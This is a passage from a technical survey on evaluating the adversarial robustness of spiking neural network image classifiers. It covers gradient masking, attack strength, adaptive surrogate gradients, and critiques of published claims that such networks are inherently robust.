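The worst-case accuracy at a given ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. There are too many perturbations to test them all, and FGSM tries only one per image. A misclassification under FGSM proves that a successful perturbation exists, but the network may also fail on perturbations that FGSM did not try. Worst-case accuracy can therefore be no higher than accuracy under FGSM, and it can be far lower.

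The table shows the accuracy that *HoSNN* reports for ordinary LIF networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, after normal training and after training on FGSM examples with the smaller budget of 2/255.

| Attack | Normal training | Training on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47% | 91.87% |
| FGSM | 20.86% | 37.93% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.54% | 12.42% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.30% | 10.63% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.69% | 8.23% |

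Each attack in a column gives an upper bound on the same worst-case accuracy, so the lowest number is the most informative. Running only FGSM on the second network would suggest 38% accuracy under attack, but its worst-case accuracy is at most about 8%. More elaborate attacks are not always stronger. For example, RFGSM is more elaborate than FGSM but left this network with a higher accuracy of 59.50%.

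A tester can tighten the bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks on each image and counting the image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all of them. If two attacks each leave 10% accuracy but fail on different images, the combined accuracy is below 10%.

### Gradient masking

A bound can be loose because the attack is too simple or because the gradient it uses is uninformative. In the second case, called gradient masking, adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the gradient does not lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had been presented at one machine learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on masking, and they broke six of these completely and one partially while staying within the original papers'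 limits on the attacker.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three causes of masked gradients. An operation without a usable derivative produces missing or incorrect gradients, a random operation produces a gradient that holds for only one draw, and a very long chain of operations can make the gradient vanish or explode. A spiking network can have all three problems at once, even if no one intended to mask its gradients, because its thresholds lack a usable derivative, a Poisson encoder is random, and unrolling the network over many layers and time steps creates a long chain of operations.

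Athalye and colleagues handled operations without a derivative by using a differentiable substitute in the backward pass only, just as surrogate-gradient attacks on SNNs do. When they used the substitute in both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. This is consistent with the poor results of the conversion attack, which replaces spiking neurons with ReLUs in both passes.

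Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. Each is a result that a properly working attack should not produce.

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM fools more images than PGD | PGD should be able to improve on a single step |
| Transfer attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker could use the transferred examples too |
| Success stays below 100% at unlimited ε | The attacker could replace the whole image |
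| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | A useful gradient should beat blind search |
| A larger ε does not raise success | Every smaller perturbation is still available |

Random sampling here means trying 100,000 or more points within the budget. For the last sign, the tester should use PGD, because FGSM can overshoot even when the gradient is sound.

*Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* reports results for a Poisson-coded VGG-11 that show the first sign, a single-step attack beating an iterative one. With BPTT gradients, FGSM fooled the network on 55.0% of images and PGD on 51.9%. On a direct-coded VGG-11, PGD was the stronger attack, as expected. The Poisson-coded network did not show the second sign, because transferred FGSM examples fooled it less often, on 40.9% of images. A tester who saw these results should treat the 48.1% of images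 that survived PGD as weak evidence of robustness.

Encoder noise may weaken PGD, because the gradient can change randomly between steps and later steps can partly cancel earlier ones, but noise alone would probably not make PGD weaker than FGSM. If each sign independently has a 60% chance of being right, FGSM moves a pixel by an average of 1.6/255 in the useful direction, and five PGD steps of 2/255 move it by about 1.9/255. Random errors would therefore shrink PGD's advantage without reversing it, so the rest of the deficit remains unexplained.

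### What the warning signs miss

Many researchers take the absence of all five signs as evidence of real robustness. Kundu and colleagues did so for their HIRE-SNN training method. On CIFAR-10, their VGG5 kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 9.1% under PGD, and adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy were weaker than white-box ones. Accuracy fell to about zero as ε grew. They addressed random sampling by argument, noting that gradient attacks did find some adversarial examples. They concluded that masking was not a significant source of the network's robustness.

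Yet Xu and colleagues later attacked a HIRE-trained network much more successfully by using a better surrogate. The checklist can miss a poor surrogate because it mostly compares attacks that use the same gradient. A moderately inaccurate gradient weakens both FGSM and PGD, so PGD can still be the stronger attack, as expected.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample from conventional networks. They tested parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, a ResNet-50 without noise had 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD. One version of the defence raised this to 60.60%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with the defence fell to 44.50%,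 lower than without it.

Another check is to run a gradient-free attack such as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). SPSA shifts each pixel up or down at random, makes a second copy of the original image with the opposite shifts, and compares the losses on the two. Averaging over several random shifts estimates the gradient using only forward passes, so a poor surrogate gradient cannot distort the estimate. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA to test classifiers that compare inputs with stored examples, and found masking in one type.

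For most of the other models, SPSA was weaker than PGD, and the paper took this as confirmation that there was no masking. That inference is fragile because SPSA used only 16 or 32 random samples per gradient, which gives a very noisy estimate for an image with hundreds of pixels. A successful SPSA attack is therefore more informative than a failed one. For an SNN, the trial shifts must also be large enough to change some spikes, or the loss may not change at all.

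### Averaging over encoder draws

The technique that exposed noise injection is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and it applies directly to Poisson coding. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all the spike trains that the encoder might produce. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker encodes the same image N times, computes a time-accumulated gradient G for each encoding, and combines them:

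Ḡ = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(Ḡ), 0, 1)

As with time steps, the attacker takes the sign only after averaging. In an iterative attack, each iteration uses new encodings.

The noise in Ḡ shrinks with the square root of N. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 0.2 and varies between encodings with a standard deviation of 0.5, following a normal distribution. A single encoding gives the right sign about 66% of the time. Averaging ten encodings raises this to 90%, and averaging 25 raises it to 98%. Averaging helps least for pixels whose average gradient is close to zero, which are also the pixels that matter least to the attack.

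Averaging over more draws leaves T unchanged, so each run is as long as the one the tester will score. Adding time steps instead runs each neuron for longer than it will run in use. Both multiply the computation. Ten draws in each of 50 iterations, for example, require 500 forward and backward passes per image.

EOT removes the encoder's noise but does not correct the surrogate, and it is unnecessary for a direct-coded network with no other randomness. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that some cases of masking may still go undetected.

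### When the training method supplies the wrong gradient

Some researchers train SNNs with local learning rules, which avoid parts of backpropagation that seem biologically implausible or hard to implement on a chip. Feedback alignment, for example, passes errors backward through fixed random matrices instead of the transposed weights. Lin and Sengupta found that such networks appear more robust than those trained with BPTT when the attacker computes gradients using the network's own training rule.

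To find out why, they took FGSM with ordinary BPTT gradients and replaced the transposed weights in the backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time. The attack grew weaker with each replacement until it levelled off at four layers. They then copied the locally trained weights into an identical SNN with a normal backward pass and used its gradients for the attack. This attack was stronger on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and DVS Gesture, so much of the apparent advantage of local learning came from poor gradients.

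In the white-box case, Lin and Sengupta's second network has the same weights, neurons and outputs as the target, so it is the target with a better backward pass, although they describe their method as using the transferability of adversarial examples. A white-box attacker can differentiate the network in any way, whatever rule its designers used to train it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also produce a network that FGSM cannot fool but other attacks can. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting and found that, during training on FGSM examples, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero even on the training data. The network overfits to the weak attack rather than to the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a typical case, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around the 13th pass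 through the training data, accuracy under FGSM jumped and accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. The same thing happened with another one-step attack.

The one-pixel example used earlier to compare FGSM with iterative steps shows how this can happen. A shift of δ changed the loss by δ − 8δ², so FGSM at ε = 0.1 raised it by 0.02. Training on FGSM examples pushes the network to lower the loss at exactly that shift. If the curve becomes δ − 12δ², the slope at zero is the same, so FGSM still shifts the pixel by 0.1, but this now lowers the loss by 0.02. The network is still vulnerable to smaller shifts, since one of about 0.04 raises the loss by 0.02.

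*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports this reversal in real networks. Before each collapse, the loss on a few training images fell after the attack step. The paper calls these images abnormal adversarial examples. Penalising them during training prevented the collapse with little extra computation.

Other remedies change the attack used in training. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), starting from a random point within the budget and taking a step of 1.25ε prevents the collapse at moderate ε, while a variant called N-FGSM retains some robustness to PGD at larger ε. The simplest safeguard, from *Fast is better than free*, is to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it drops.

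A finished network that has collapsed typically has high accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD. This can happen without any of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, because PGD is still the stronger attack, as it should be. However, a large gap can also occur without a collapse. In the *HoSNN* results, the LIF network trained on FGSM examples had 38% accuracy under FGSM and 12% under seven-step PGD, but the same network trained normally had less than 1% under PGD. Training with FGSM had therefore helped somewhat, though far less than a test with FGSM would suggest.

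### An adaptive surrogate

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, presented at the 2026 conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, addresses both the surrogate and the iterative attack. In it, Wang and colleagues begin by measuring how badly a surrogate's gradient vanishes. For a neuron whose potential lies a distance d from the threshold, on either side, they take the area under the surrogate within that distance:

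V(d) = ∫ φ(θ + z) dz, from z = −d to z = d

The total area is 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that almost all of the curve lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does, which leaves the neuron with hardly any gradient. The exact derivative has all its area at the threshold itself, so V = 1 for every other potential. For the arctangent surrogate with sharpness k,

V(d) = (2/π) · arctan(πkd/2)

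At a distance of 0.5, V is 0.64 for k = 2 and 0.92 for k = 10.

A sharper surrogate is closer to the real spike function, so the attacker wants the largest k that does not make the gradient vanish too much. Wang and colleagues set a ceiling A on the average of V. The surrogate never rises with distance from the threshold, so each further bit of distance adds no more area than the one before. This makes V a concave function, and for such functions the average of V(d) cannot exceed V at the average distance d̄. Setting V(d̄) = A therefore guarantees the ceiling:

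k = 2 · tan(πA/2) / (π · d̄)

With A = 0.87, k is about 3.07/d̄. A neuron that stays 0.2 from its threshold has a k of about 15, and one that stays 3 away has a k of about 1.

The average runs over the iterations of the attack, during which the potentials shift. The attack keeps a running estimate M of each distance and a running estimate D of how much the distance deviates from M:

M ← 0.9 · M + 0.1 · d

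D ← 0.9 · D + 0.1 · |d − M|

k = ω / (M + 1.5 · D)

Here ω is the constant set by A (3.07 in the example). The term with D lowers k for neurons whose potentials fluctuate. The method sets k separately for each neuron, time step and image. This is its main difference from the potential-dependent surrogate, which sets its width for a whole channel. Wang and colleagues call the method the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient.

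### A steadier iterative attack

Ordinary PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged with this surrogate even after hundreds of iterations. Wang and colleagues therefore designed stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD). From the input gradient g, it updates two running totals for each pixel value and computes a step:

m ← 0.5 · m + g / ‖g‖₁

v ← 0.8 · v + g² / ‖g²‖₁

step = clip(η · m / √(v + ξ), −η, η)

The squares and the division apply to each entry separately. η is the current maximum step, which follows Auto-PGD's schedule, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The attack adds the step to the image, then moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value.

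If the scaled gradients of two pixels always have the same size, but one keeps its sign while the other alternates, m builds up to twice that size for the first pixel and settles at two thirds of it for the second. Because v is the same for both, the first pixel moves three times as far per step, unless it reaches the cap. FGSM and PGD use only the sign, so they would move both pixels by the same amount.

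The cap stops any single pixel from changing too much in one step. Without it, the attack is close to Adam, a common optimiser for training networks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the uncapped version beat Auto-PGD at low iteration counts but fell behind it at higher ones.

### How far accuracy fell

Wang and colleagues trained spiking networks with four published methods: plain adversarial training, two versions of it that also regularise either the weights (RAT) or the input gradient (SR), and TRADES, which balances clean and robust accuracy. They attacked each network for 100 iterations at ε = 8/255.

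The reported success rates are almost certainly the share of all test images misclassified after the attack, including those the network got wrong from the start. On CIFAR10-DVS, every rate is a multiple of 0.1%, which fits a denominator of all 1,000 test recordings. On CIFAR-100, the rates far exceed the clean accuracy, so they cannot count only images that changed from right to wrong. The accuracies below are 100% minus these rates.

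| Dataset and training | Clean | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, Auto-PGD | Adaptive surrogate, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 78.69% | 24.62% | 15.94% | 11.56% |
| CIFAR-10, RAT | 80.03% | 29.19% | 18.51% | 13.56% |
| CIFAR-10, plain + SR | 77.93% | 39.18% | 26.24% | 23.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.06% | 33.73% | 24.09% | 20.44% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 51.90% | 11.78% | 8.40% | 6.81% |
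| CIFAR10-DVS, plain | 79.70% | 63.90% | 53.00% | 50.90% |

The first two networks lost more than half of their apparent robustness. The order of the four methods on CIFAR-10 did not change, so the standard attack had ranked them correctly but overstated the robustness of each. The drop was much smaller for a TRADES network on CIFAR10-DVS, which fell only from 65.8% to 63.2%. Wang and colleagues trained these networks themselves, so the drops show how much the standard attack misses but cannot be used directly to correct the figures in the original papers.

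Much of the attack's gain comes from choosing a better surrogate width, and the rest from adapting it. Under SA-PGD with the triangular surrogate used in training, the plain CIFAR-10 network kept 24.89% accuracy. The best fixed triangle width lowered this to 18.93%, and adaptive widths lowered it to 10.47%. SA-PGD itself added almost nothing when combined with the training surrogate, because a better optimiser helps little when the gradient is poor.

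The most misleading case was the parallel spiking neuron, which has no reset and learns a separate threshold for each time step. On CIFAR-10, a network of these neurons had 77.37% accuracy on clean images. Under SA-PGD, its accuracy was 56.57% when the attack used HART's gradient and 21.38% with the training surrogate, but only 1.44% with the adaptive one. HART was derived for ordinary leaky neurons, and a tester who relied on it would have reported that this network was highly robust.

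A stronger attack can also reverse comparisons between architectures. Under Auto-PGD with the training surrogate, a 43-layer residual SNN appeared more robust than a 19-layer one, with 27.21% accuracy against 24.62%. Under the full new attack, accuracy was 8.57% for the deeper network and 11.56% for the shallower one.

The adaptive surrogate did not always produce the strongest attack. Against a Poisson-coded network, with ten encoder draws in each of 50 iterations, HART reduced accuracy to 36.40% and the adaptive surrogate reduced it to 37.16%.

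In these tests, RGA and the potential-dependent surrogate both did worse than the training surrogate on the plain CIFAR-10 network, although the papers that introduced them reported the opposite. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier tests, which ran about ten PGD iterations and so favoured a gradient that raises the loss quickly at first. Adversarial training may also matter, since their networks had it and most of the earlier ones did not.

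A plateau as iterations increase can also be misleading. Kundu and colleagues took a plateau after 40 iterations as a sign that their gradient was sound. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the loss levelled off with all the older gradients but kept rising with the adaptive one, which began to converge only near 1,000 iterations. A plateau may therefore mean that the attack cannot find more adversarial examples with that gradient, even though more exist.

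The new accuracy figures are upper bounds too, since raising the coefficient of D from 1.5 to 3.5 lowered the plain CIFAR-10 network's accuracy further, from 11.56% to 10.70%. The adaptive surrogate requires modestly more computation than the training surrogate. For 100 iterations on 256 images, it took 15.4 seconds and 13.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11.3 seconds and 9.5 gigabytes.

### What a report must state

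- the threat model, including whether the attack is targeted and where any transferred examples come from
- ε and its pixel scale, or the permitted number and kind of changes for event data
- the encoding, T, the neuron's leak and reset rule, and how the network turns its output into a class
- every surrogate and other gradient tried, with widths
- the attack's step size, number of iterations and restarts
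- clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the number of test images, with the denominator of any success rate
- the number of encoder draws used for each gradient and for scoring
- accuracy over a range of ε, and the spread over training seeds
- the results of the checks for gradient masking, including PGD runs long enough to show whether accuracy is still falling

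## What the tests show about spiking networks

Researchers have often claimed that SNNs resist adversarial examples better than conventional networks, even without special training. Many of the tests behind this claim used FGSM or PGD with a single approximate gradient, so their results depend on how good that gradient was.

### The claim of inherent robustness

Sharmin and colleagues tested the claim on three architectures. For each one, they compared an ANN, an SNN converted from an ANN, and an SNN that they trained further by backpropagation after conversion (the "trained SNN" in the tables below). The SNNs used Poisson coding. All attacks used ε = 8/255, and PGD took seven steps. In the white-box tests, they attacked each network with examples computed from its own gradient. In the transfer tests, they attacked all three networks with the same examples, computed on a separately trained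 ANN. The table gives accuracies.

| Network and attack | White-box: ANN | White-box: converted SNN | White-box: trained SNN | Transfer: ANN | Transfer: converted SNN | Transfer: trained SNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10, FGSM | 10.4% | 7.7% | 15.0% | 18.9% | 19.3% | 21.5% |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10, PGD | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, FGSM | 28.9% | 28.8% | 31.3% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
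| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, PGD | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100, FGSM | 17.1% | 10.5% | 15.5% | 21.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100, PGD | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

In the white-box tests, the trained SNN outperformed the ANN by 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but did worse on CIFAR-100. Sharmin and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to differences in attack strength, since the two networks yield gradients of different quality. Such differences could also account for the SNN's advantage on CIFAR-10.

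The conclusion is therefore based on the transfer tests, which don't use the target's own gradient. The trained SNN's advantage over the ANN was 2.6, 0.1 and 0.2 points under FGSM and 6.7, 5.0 and 0.9 points under PGD. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.1 points is ten images. The examples were also generated from an ANN and should work best against another ANN, which favours the trained SNN in this comparison. The converted SNN, which closely imitates an ANN, scored almost the same as the ANN throughout.

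Sharmin and colleagues also varied the source of the transferred examples, using VGG5 networks on CIFAR-10. The table again gives the target's accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Target | FGSM from ANN | FGSM from converted SNN | FGSM from trained SNN | PGD from ANN | PGD from converted SNN | PGD from trained SNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANN | 18.9% | 32.7% | 31.3% | 4.7% | 31.7% | 13.8% |
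| Converted SNN | 19.2% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 11.6% | 32.4% | 14.3% |
| Trained SNN | 21.5% | 38.8% | 32.9% | 9.7% | 43.6% | 17.0% |

Examples from the ANN were the strongest against every target. FGSM examples from the trained SNN reduced a conventional target's accuracy to 31.3%, while those from another ANN reduced it to 18.9%. This suggests that the SNN gradients were poor. If so, the SNNs' white-box accuracies in the first table are probably too high.

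The two tables also give different accuracies for the trained SNN on PGD examples from an ANN, 16.0% in the first and 9.7% in the second, although the architecture and the stated attack are the same. In the second table, the converted SNN has a higher accuracy on these examples, 11.6%, which contradicts the conclusion that the trained SNN is the most robust under every transfer attack.

### Time steps, encoding and leak

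Sharmin and colleagues offer three explanations for the robustness they found: the coarse input that Poisson coding produces, the nonlinearity of spiking neurons, and leak.

To test how the input affects robustness, researchers trained the VGG5 SNN with different numbers of time steps (T) and attacked it with transferred FGSM examples. Reducing T from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under attack by about 5 points and lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5%. These images had only 4 bits per colour value, and reducing them to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack further. Changing T hardly affected converted SNNs, which used 300 to 2,000 time steps, but reducing the images to 2 bits raised these networks' accuracy under attack from about 21% to about 28%.

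Random noise is a more likely cause of the effect of T than the coarse levels of the average spike image, the cause Sharmin and colleagues give. At T = 50 the possible averages are 0.02 apart, which is already less than the perturbation of 8/255, or 0.031. For a pixel of medium brightness, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.071 at 50 steps, 0.041 at 150 and 0.029 at 300. T had an effect only over the range where this noise was larger than the perturbation.

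Reducing the number of bits works differently. With 4 bits, neighbouring levels are 0.067 apart, so if values are evenly spread, an upward shift of 0.031 moves just under half of them to the next level and leaves the rest unchanged. With 2 bits, only about 9% of values change, but each jumps by a third of the full range. An attacker who knows the levels could concentrate on pixels close to a boundary, whereas an attack computed on another network would target those pixels only by chance.

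Sharmin and colleagues passed a clean image and its adversarial version through a single layer of ReLUs and a single layer of LIF neurons. The Euclidean length of the difference stayed at 0.6 after the ReLUs and fell to 0.3 after the LIF neurons, averaged over time. This is weak evidence, because classification depends on the size of the perturbation compared with the differences between classes. A layer that halved both the image and the perturbation would give the same result without making the image any easier to classify.

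To study the effect of leak, Sharmin and colleagues derived the firing rate of an LIF neuron with constant input. They used the formula that RGA later adopted, but without rounding. With a threshold of five times the input, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the rate from 0.196 to 0.178, and at λ = 0.8 the neuron no longer spikes. They argue that fewer spikes make the network more robust. In their transfer tests, accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose by 3 to 6 points as they lowered λ to 0.95, while clean accuracy varied by about 2 points.

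### Leak under a better gradient

*Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* tested whether the benefit of leak extends to a deeper network and a stronger attack. The researchers trained six direct-coded VGG-11 SNNs on CIFAR-10, with λ between 0.5 and 1, and one ANN with quantised activations, which, like firing rates, can take only a limited number of values. They attacked all seven with white-box FGSM. With BPTT gradients, the attack's success rate on the SNNs fluctuated around its rate on the ANN. With RGA, which replaces individual spikes with firing rates in the backward pass, the success rate was higher on every SNN than on the ANN. The researchers concluded that LIF neurons offer no advantage at any of these leak settings.

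The apparent effect of leak depends on which gradient the attack uses. With BPTT, a network with strong leak seems easier to fool than one without leak, the opposite of what Sharmin and colleagues found. With RGA, the success rate hardly depends on leak.

The transfer results in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* also do not support a benefit from leak. FGSM examples computed with RGA succeeded on 79.6% of images at λ = 0.5, 77.3% at λ = 0.9 and 73.3% at λ = 1. With BPTT, the rates were 77.8%, 73.4% and 68.0%. The source networks may explain this trend, since BPTT appears to give better gradients on networks with more leak. Sharmin and colleagues avoided that problem by using an ANN as the source, but they tested a shallower network with Poisson coding and a much narrower range of λ. Leak could still have a small benefit in their setting.

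The number of time steps, T, has little effect on attack success under direct coding, which supports the view that it matters mainly when the encoder is random. Doubling T from 8 to 16 lowered RGA's white-box FGSM success from 93.7% to 92.4% and its transfer success from 73.3% to 73.1%.

Poisson coding has a much larger effect. At T = 16, the direct-coded VGG-11 had 93.0% clean accuracy and, judging by the attack's success rate, about 7% accuracy under FGSM with RGA. The Poisson-coded network had only 86.7% clean accuracy but kept about 36% under attack. Under PGD, accuracy was about 0.2% with direct coding and about 37% with Poisson coding. Since PGD should not be weaker than FGSM, the Poisson figures are probably too high. Still, a random encoder seems to give some real protection, although clean accuracy was about 6 points lower in this case.

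### Do SNNs need larger perturbations?

The paper that introduced the gradient-to-spike attack also compares SNNs and ANNs with the same architecture on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It uses the basic iterative method against the ANNs and the gradient-to-spike attack against the Poisson-coded SNNs, with the raised threshold in the next-to-last layer. Both attacks had high success rates, but the SNNs required larger perturbations. Examples made for the ANNs fooled the SNNs in fewer than 12% of cases. The paper concludes that SNNs are more robust, and credits their binary activity and their leaky neurons, which filter out weak noise.

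However, the perturbations came from two different algorithms. For images, the attack on the SNN averages changes of −1, 0 or +1 over 15 time steps, so each pixel changes in steps of 1/15 (about 0.067), which is more than twice a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack's random flips may also add unnecessary changes. The SNNs' larger perturbations could therefore reflect a less precise search.

The transfer rate of less than 12% is also far from Sharmin and colleagues' result, where FGSM examples from an ANN reduced the trained SNN's accuracy from 89.3% to 21.5%. A likely reason is that the gradient-to-spike attack stops as soon as it fools the source network, whereas Sharmin and colleagues' FGSM examples used the whole perturbation budget. If the attack on the ANNs also stopped as soon as it succeeded, its examples lay only just across the ANN's class boundary, and a slightly different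 boundary would be enough for another network to classify them correctly.

### Sensitivity at individual time steps

In their 2026 work on temporal granularity, Xu and colleagues argue that averaging the gradient over time hides weaknesses at particular steps. Their attack perturbs each time step using that step's own gradient. They report an advantage of up to 5% over standard PGD on CIFAR10-DVS.

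An attacker can change event data separately at each time step, but doing this for a still image would require access to the encoded sequence. A network can be vulnerable to such changes and still resist every permitted change to the image itself, so a successful attack on the encoded sequence does not show that ordinary FGSM underestimates how vulnerable an image classifier is.

Xu and colleagues also measure sensitivity without generating adversarial examples. They consider how much a small change δ at step t alters the network's output probabilities f(y). As their measure of this change they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. To second order it equals

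½ · δᵀ F[t] δ, with F[t] = the average over y of ∇log f(y) · ∇log f(y)ᵀ

where the gradients are with respect to the input at step t, and the average weights each class y by its probability. Their derivation drops a term with second derivatives to save computation. That term is in fact exactly zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so the second derivatives cancel.

Their defence penalises this sensitivity at every time step. On a VGG-11 with T = 4, a penalty strength of 80 gave 91.90% clean accuracy and 0.23% under PGD on CIFAR-10. A strength of 100, which they chose, gave 90.89% and 4.25%. Doubling the strength to 200 lowered clean accuracy by almost 6 more points and left PGD accuracy at 4.00%. The penalty seems to make the network less sensitive to very small changes without protecting it much against the changes PGD produces.

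### Undefended networks that score like defended ones

Luu and Luu (2025), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, report that some SNNs with no defence match specially trained ones. They tested SEW-ResNets, residual networks whose shortcut connections combine spikes element by element. The networks used IF neurons, ten time steps and phase coding, which sends the binary digits of a pixel's brightness as spikes with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

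The table compares the 50-layer SEW-ResNet with a wide residual network (WRN-16) trained with SNN-RAT, a form of adversarial training that also regularises the weights. The attacks were FGSM and seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The SNN-RAT figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the paper that introduced the method.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SNN-RAT | 92.69% | 50.78% | 22.71% |
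| CIFAR-10 | SEW-ResNet50, undefended | 73.34% | 51.09% | 40.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNN-RAT | 69.32% | 28.08% | 11.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | SEW-ResNet50, undefended | 38.91% | 21.27% | 16.03% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | SNN-RAT | 76.12% | 40.16% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | SEW-ResNet50, undefended | 76.53% | 48.52% | 22.34% |

On the two image datasets, the undefended network's clean accuracy was 19 and 30 points lower, so it is a poor substitute for a defended one even if its robustness is real. On CIFAR10-DVS, however, the two networks had about the same clean accuracy, so poor classification cannot fully explain the apparent robustness.

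Luu and Luu attribute the result to sparse gradients. In a SEW-ResNet18, they found that many gradient entries were zero, including 37.88% at the max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. They replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole window. On CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points in the 18-, 34- and 50-layer networks, and clean accuracy rose by about 2 points. FGSM accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, FGSM accuracy rose slightly in the two deeper networks, although the published table marks these changes as decreases.

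Pooling is only part of the explanation, since the 50-layer network with average pooling still had 33.29% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Luu and Luu attribute the remaining zeros to spiking itself. But their attack used the arctangent surrogate, which is positive at every membrane potential and so can create a zero only by rounding.

They also offer a theoretical reason for the low clean accuracy. The input gradient and the weight gradient of the first layer pass through the same later layers, so zeros there weaken both the attack and the training. This explanation is plausible, but their bound on the number of nonzero weight-gradient entries does not follow from the proof. They derive upper bounds for two quantities and divide one by the other, which does not bound the ratio of the quantities.

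These networks are probably less robust than the attack results suggest. Luu and Luu used one surrogate and no more than seven PGD steps. Extracting binary digits is another operation without a useful derivative, so the result also depends on how the attack handles the encoder. They checked that the gradient's size remained stable, but a gradient of stable size can still point in an unhelpful direction. They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced the results and call for stronger attacks designed for SNNs with very sparse gradients.

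### Adversarial training with weight regularisation

SNN-RAT rests on a Lipschitz analysis, which limits how far a change in the input can alter the output. For a layer that only multiplies its input by weights W, the limit is

‖Wδ‖∞ ≤ L · ‖δ‖∞, with L = maxᵢ Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|

If two consecutive layers have Lipschitz constants of 3 and 4, an input change of 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.12. Smaller weights lower this limit. The ordinary Lipschitz constant is infinite for a spiking neuron, because an arbitrarily small input change can produce a whole spike, so the analysis has to be adapted to spike trains. *MPD-SGR* describes the method as adversarial training combined with weight regularisation derived from such an analysis.

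According to figures that Luu and Luu cite from the SNN-RAT paper, an undefended VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy of 73.33% on clean images, 5.30% under FGSM and 0.02% under PGD. With SNN-RAT, the accuracies were 70.89%, 25.86% and 10.38%. The defence seemed to raise PGD accuracy by 10 points and lower clean accuracy by 2.4 points.

Later attacks, including Özdenizci and Legenstein's set of surrogates, removed much of SNN-RAT's apparent robustness. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024) trained their own SNN-RAT networks and attacked them with a similar set that also included RGA. Their VGG-11's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.44% on clean images to 11.53% under ten-step PGD, 6.41% under 50-step PGD and 3.26% under ten-step Auto-PGD.

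Plain adversarial training did better in the same tests, with 18.18%, 14.63% and 10.36%, though its clean accuracy was half a point lower. But in the retests with the adaptive surrogate, weight regularisation was about 2 points ahead, so the evidence that it adds anything to adversarial training is mixed.

### Regularising the input gradient

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that starts from a comparison between adversarial and random perturbations. Let g be the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the image, with k nonzero entries. In the linear approximation, the largest squared change that an attacker can cause is

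ε² · (Σᵢ |gᵢ|)²

If each pixel instead shifts by a random amount between −ε and ε, the average squared change is

ε² · Σᵢ gᵢ² / 3

because a uniform random number in this range has a variance of ε²/3. The ratio of the two is

3 · (Σᵢ |gᵢ|)² / Σᵢ gᵢ²

It equals 3 if only one gradient entry is nonzero. With k nonzero entries, it is at most 3k, which it reaches when they all have equal size. A sparse gradient therefore narrows the gap between the worst perturbation and a random one.

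However, a network with a narrow gap is not necessarily robust. For example, a classifier that depends steeply on a single pixel has the smallest possible ratio but is easy to fool.

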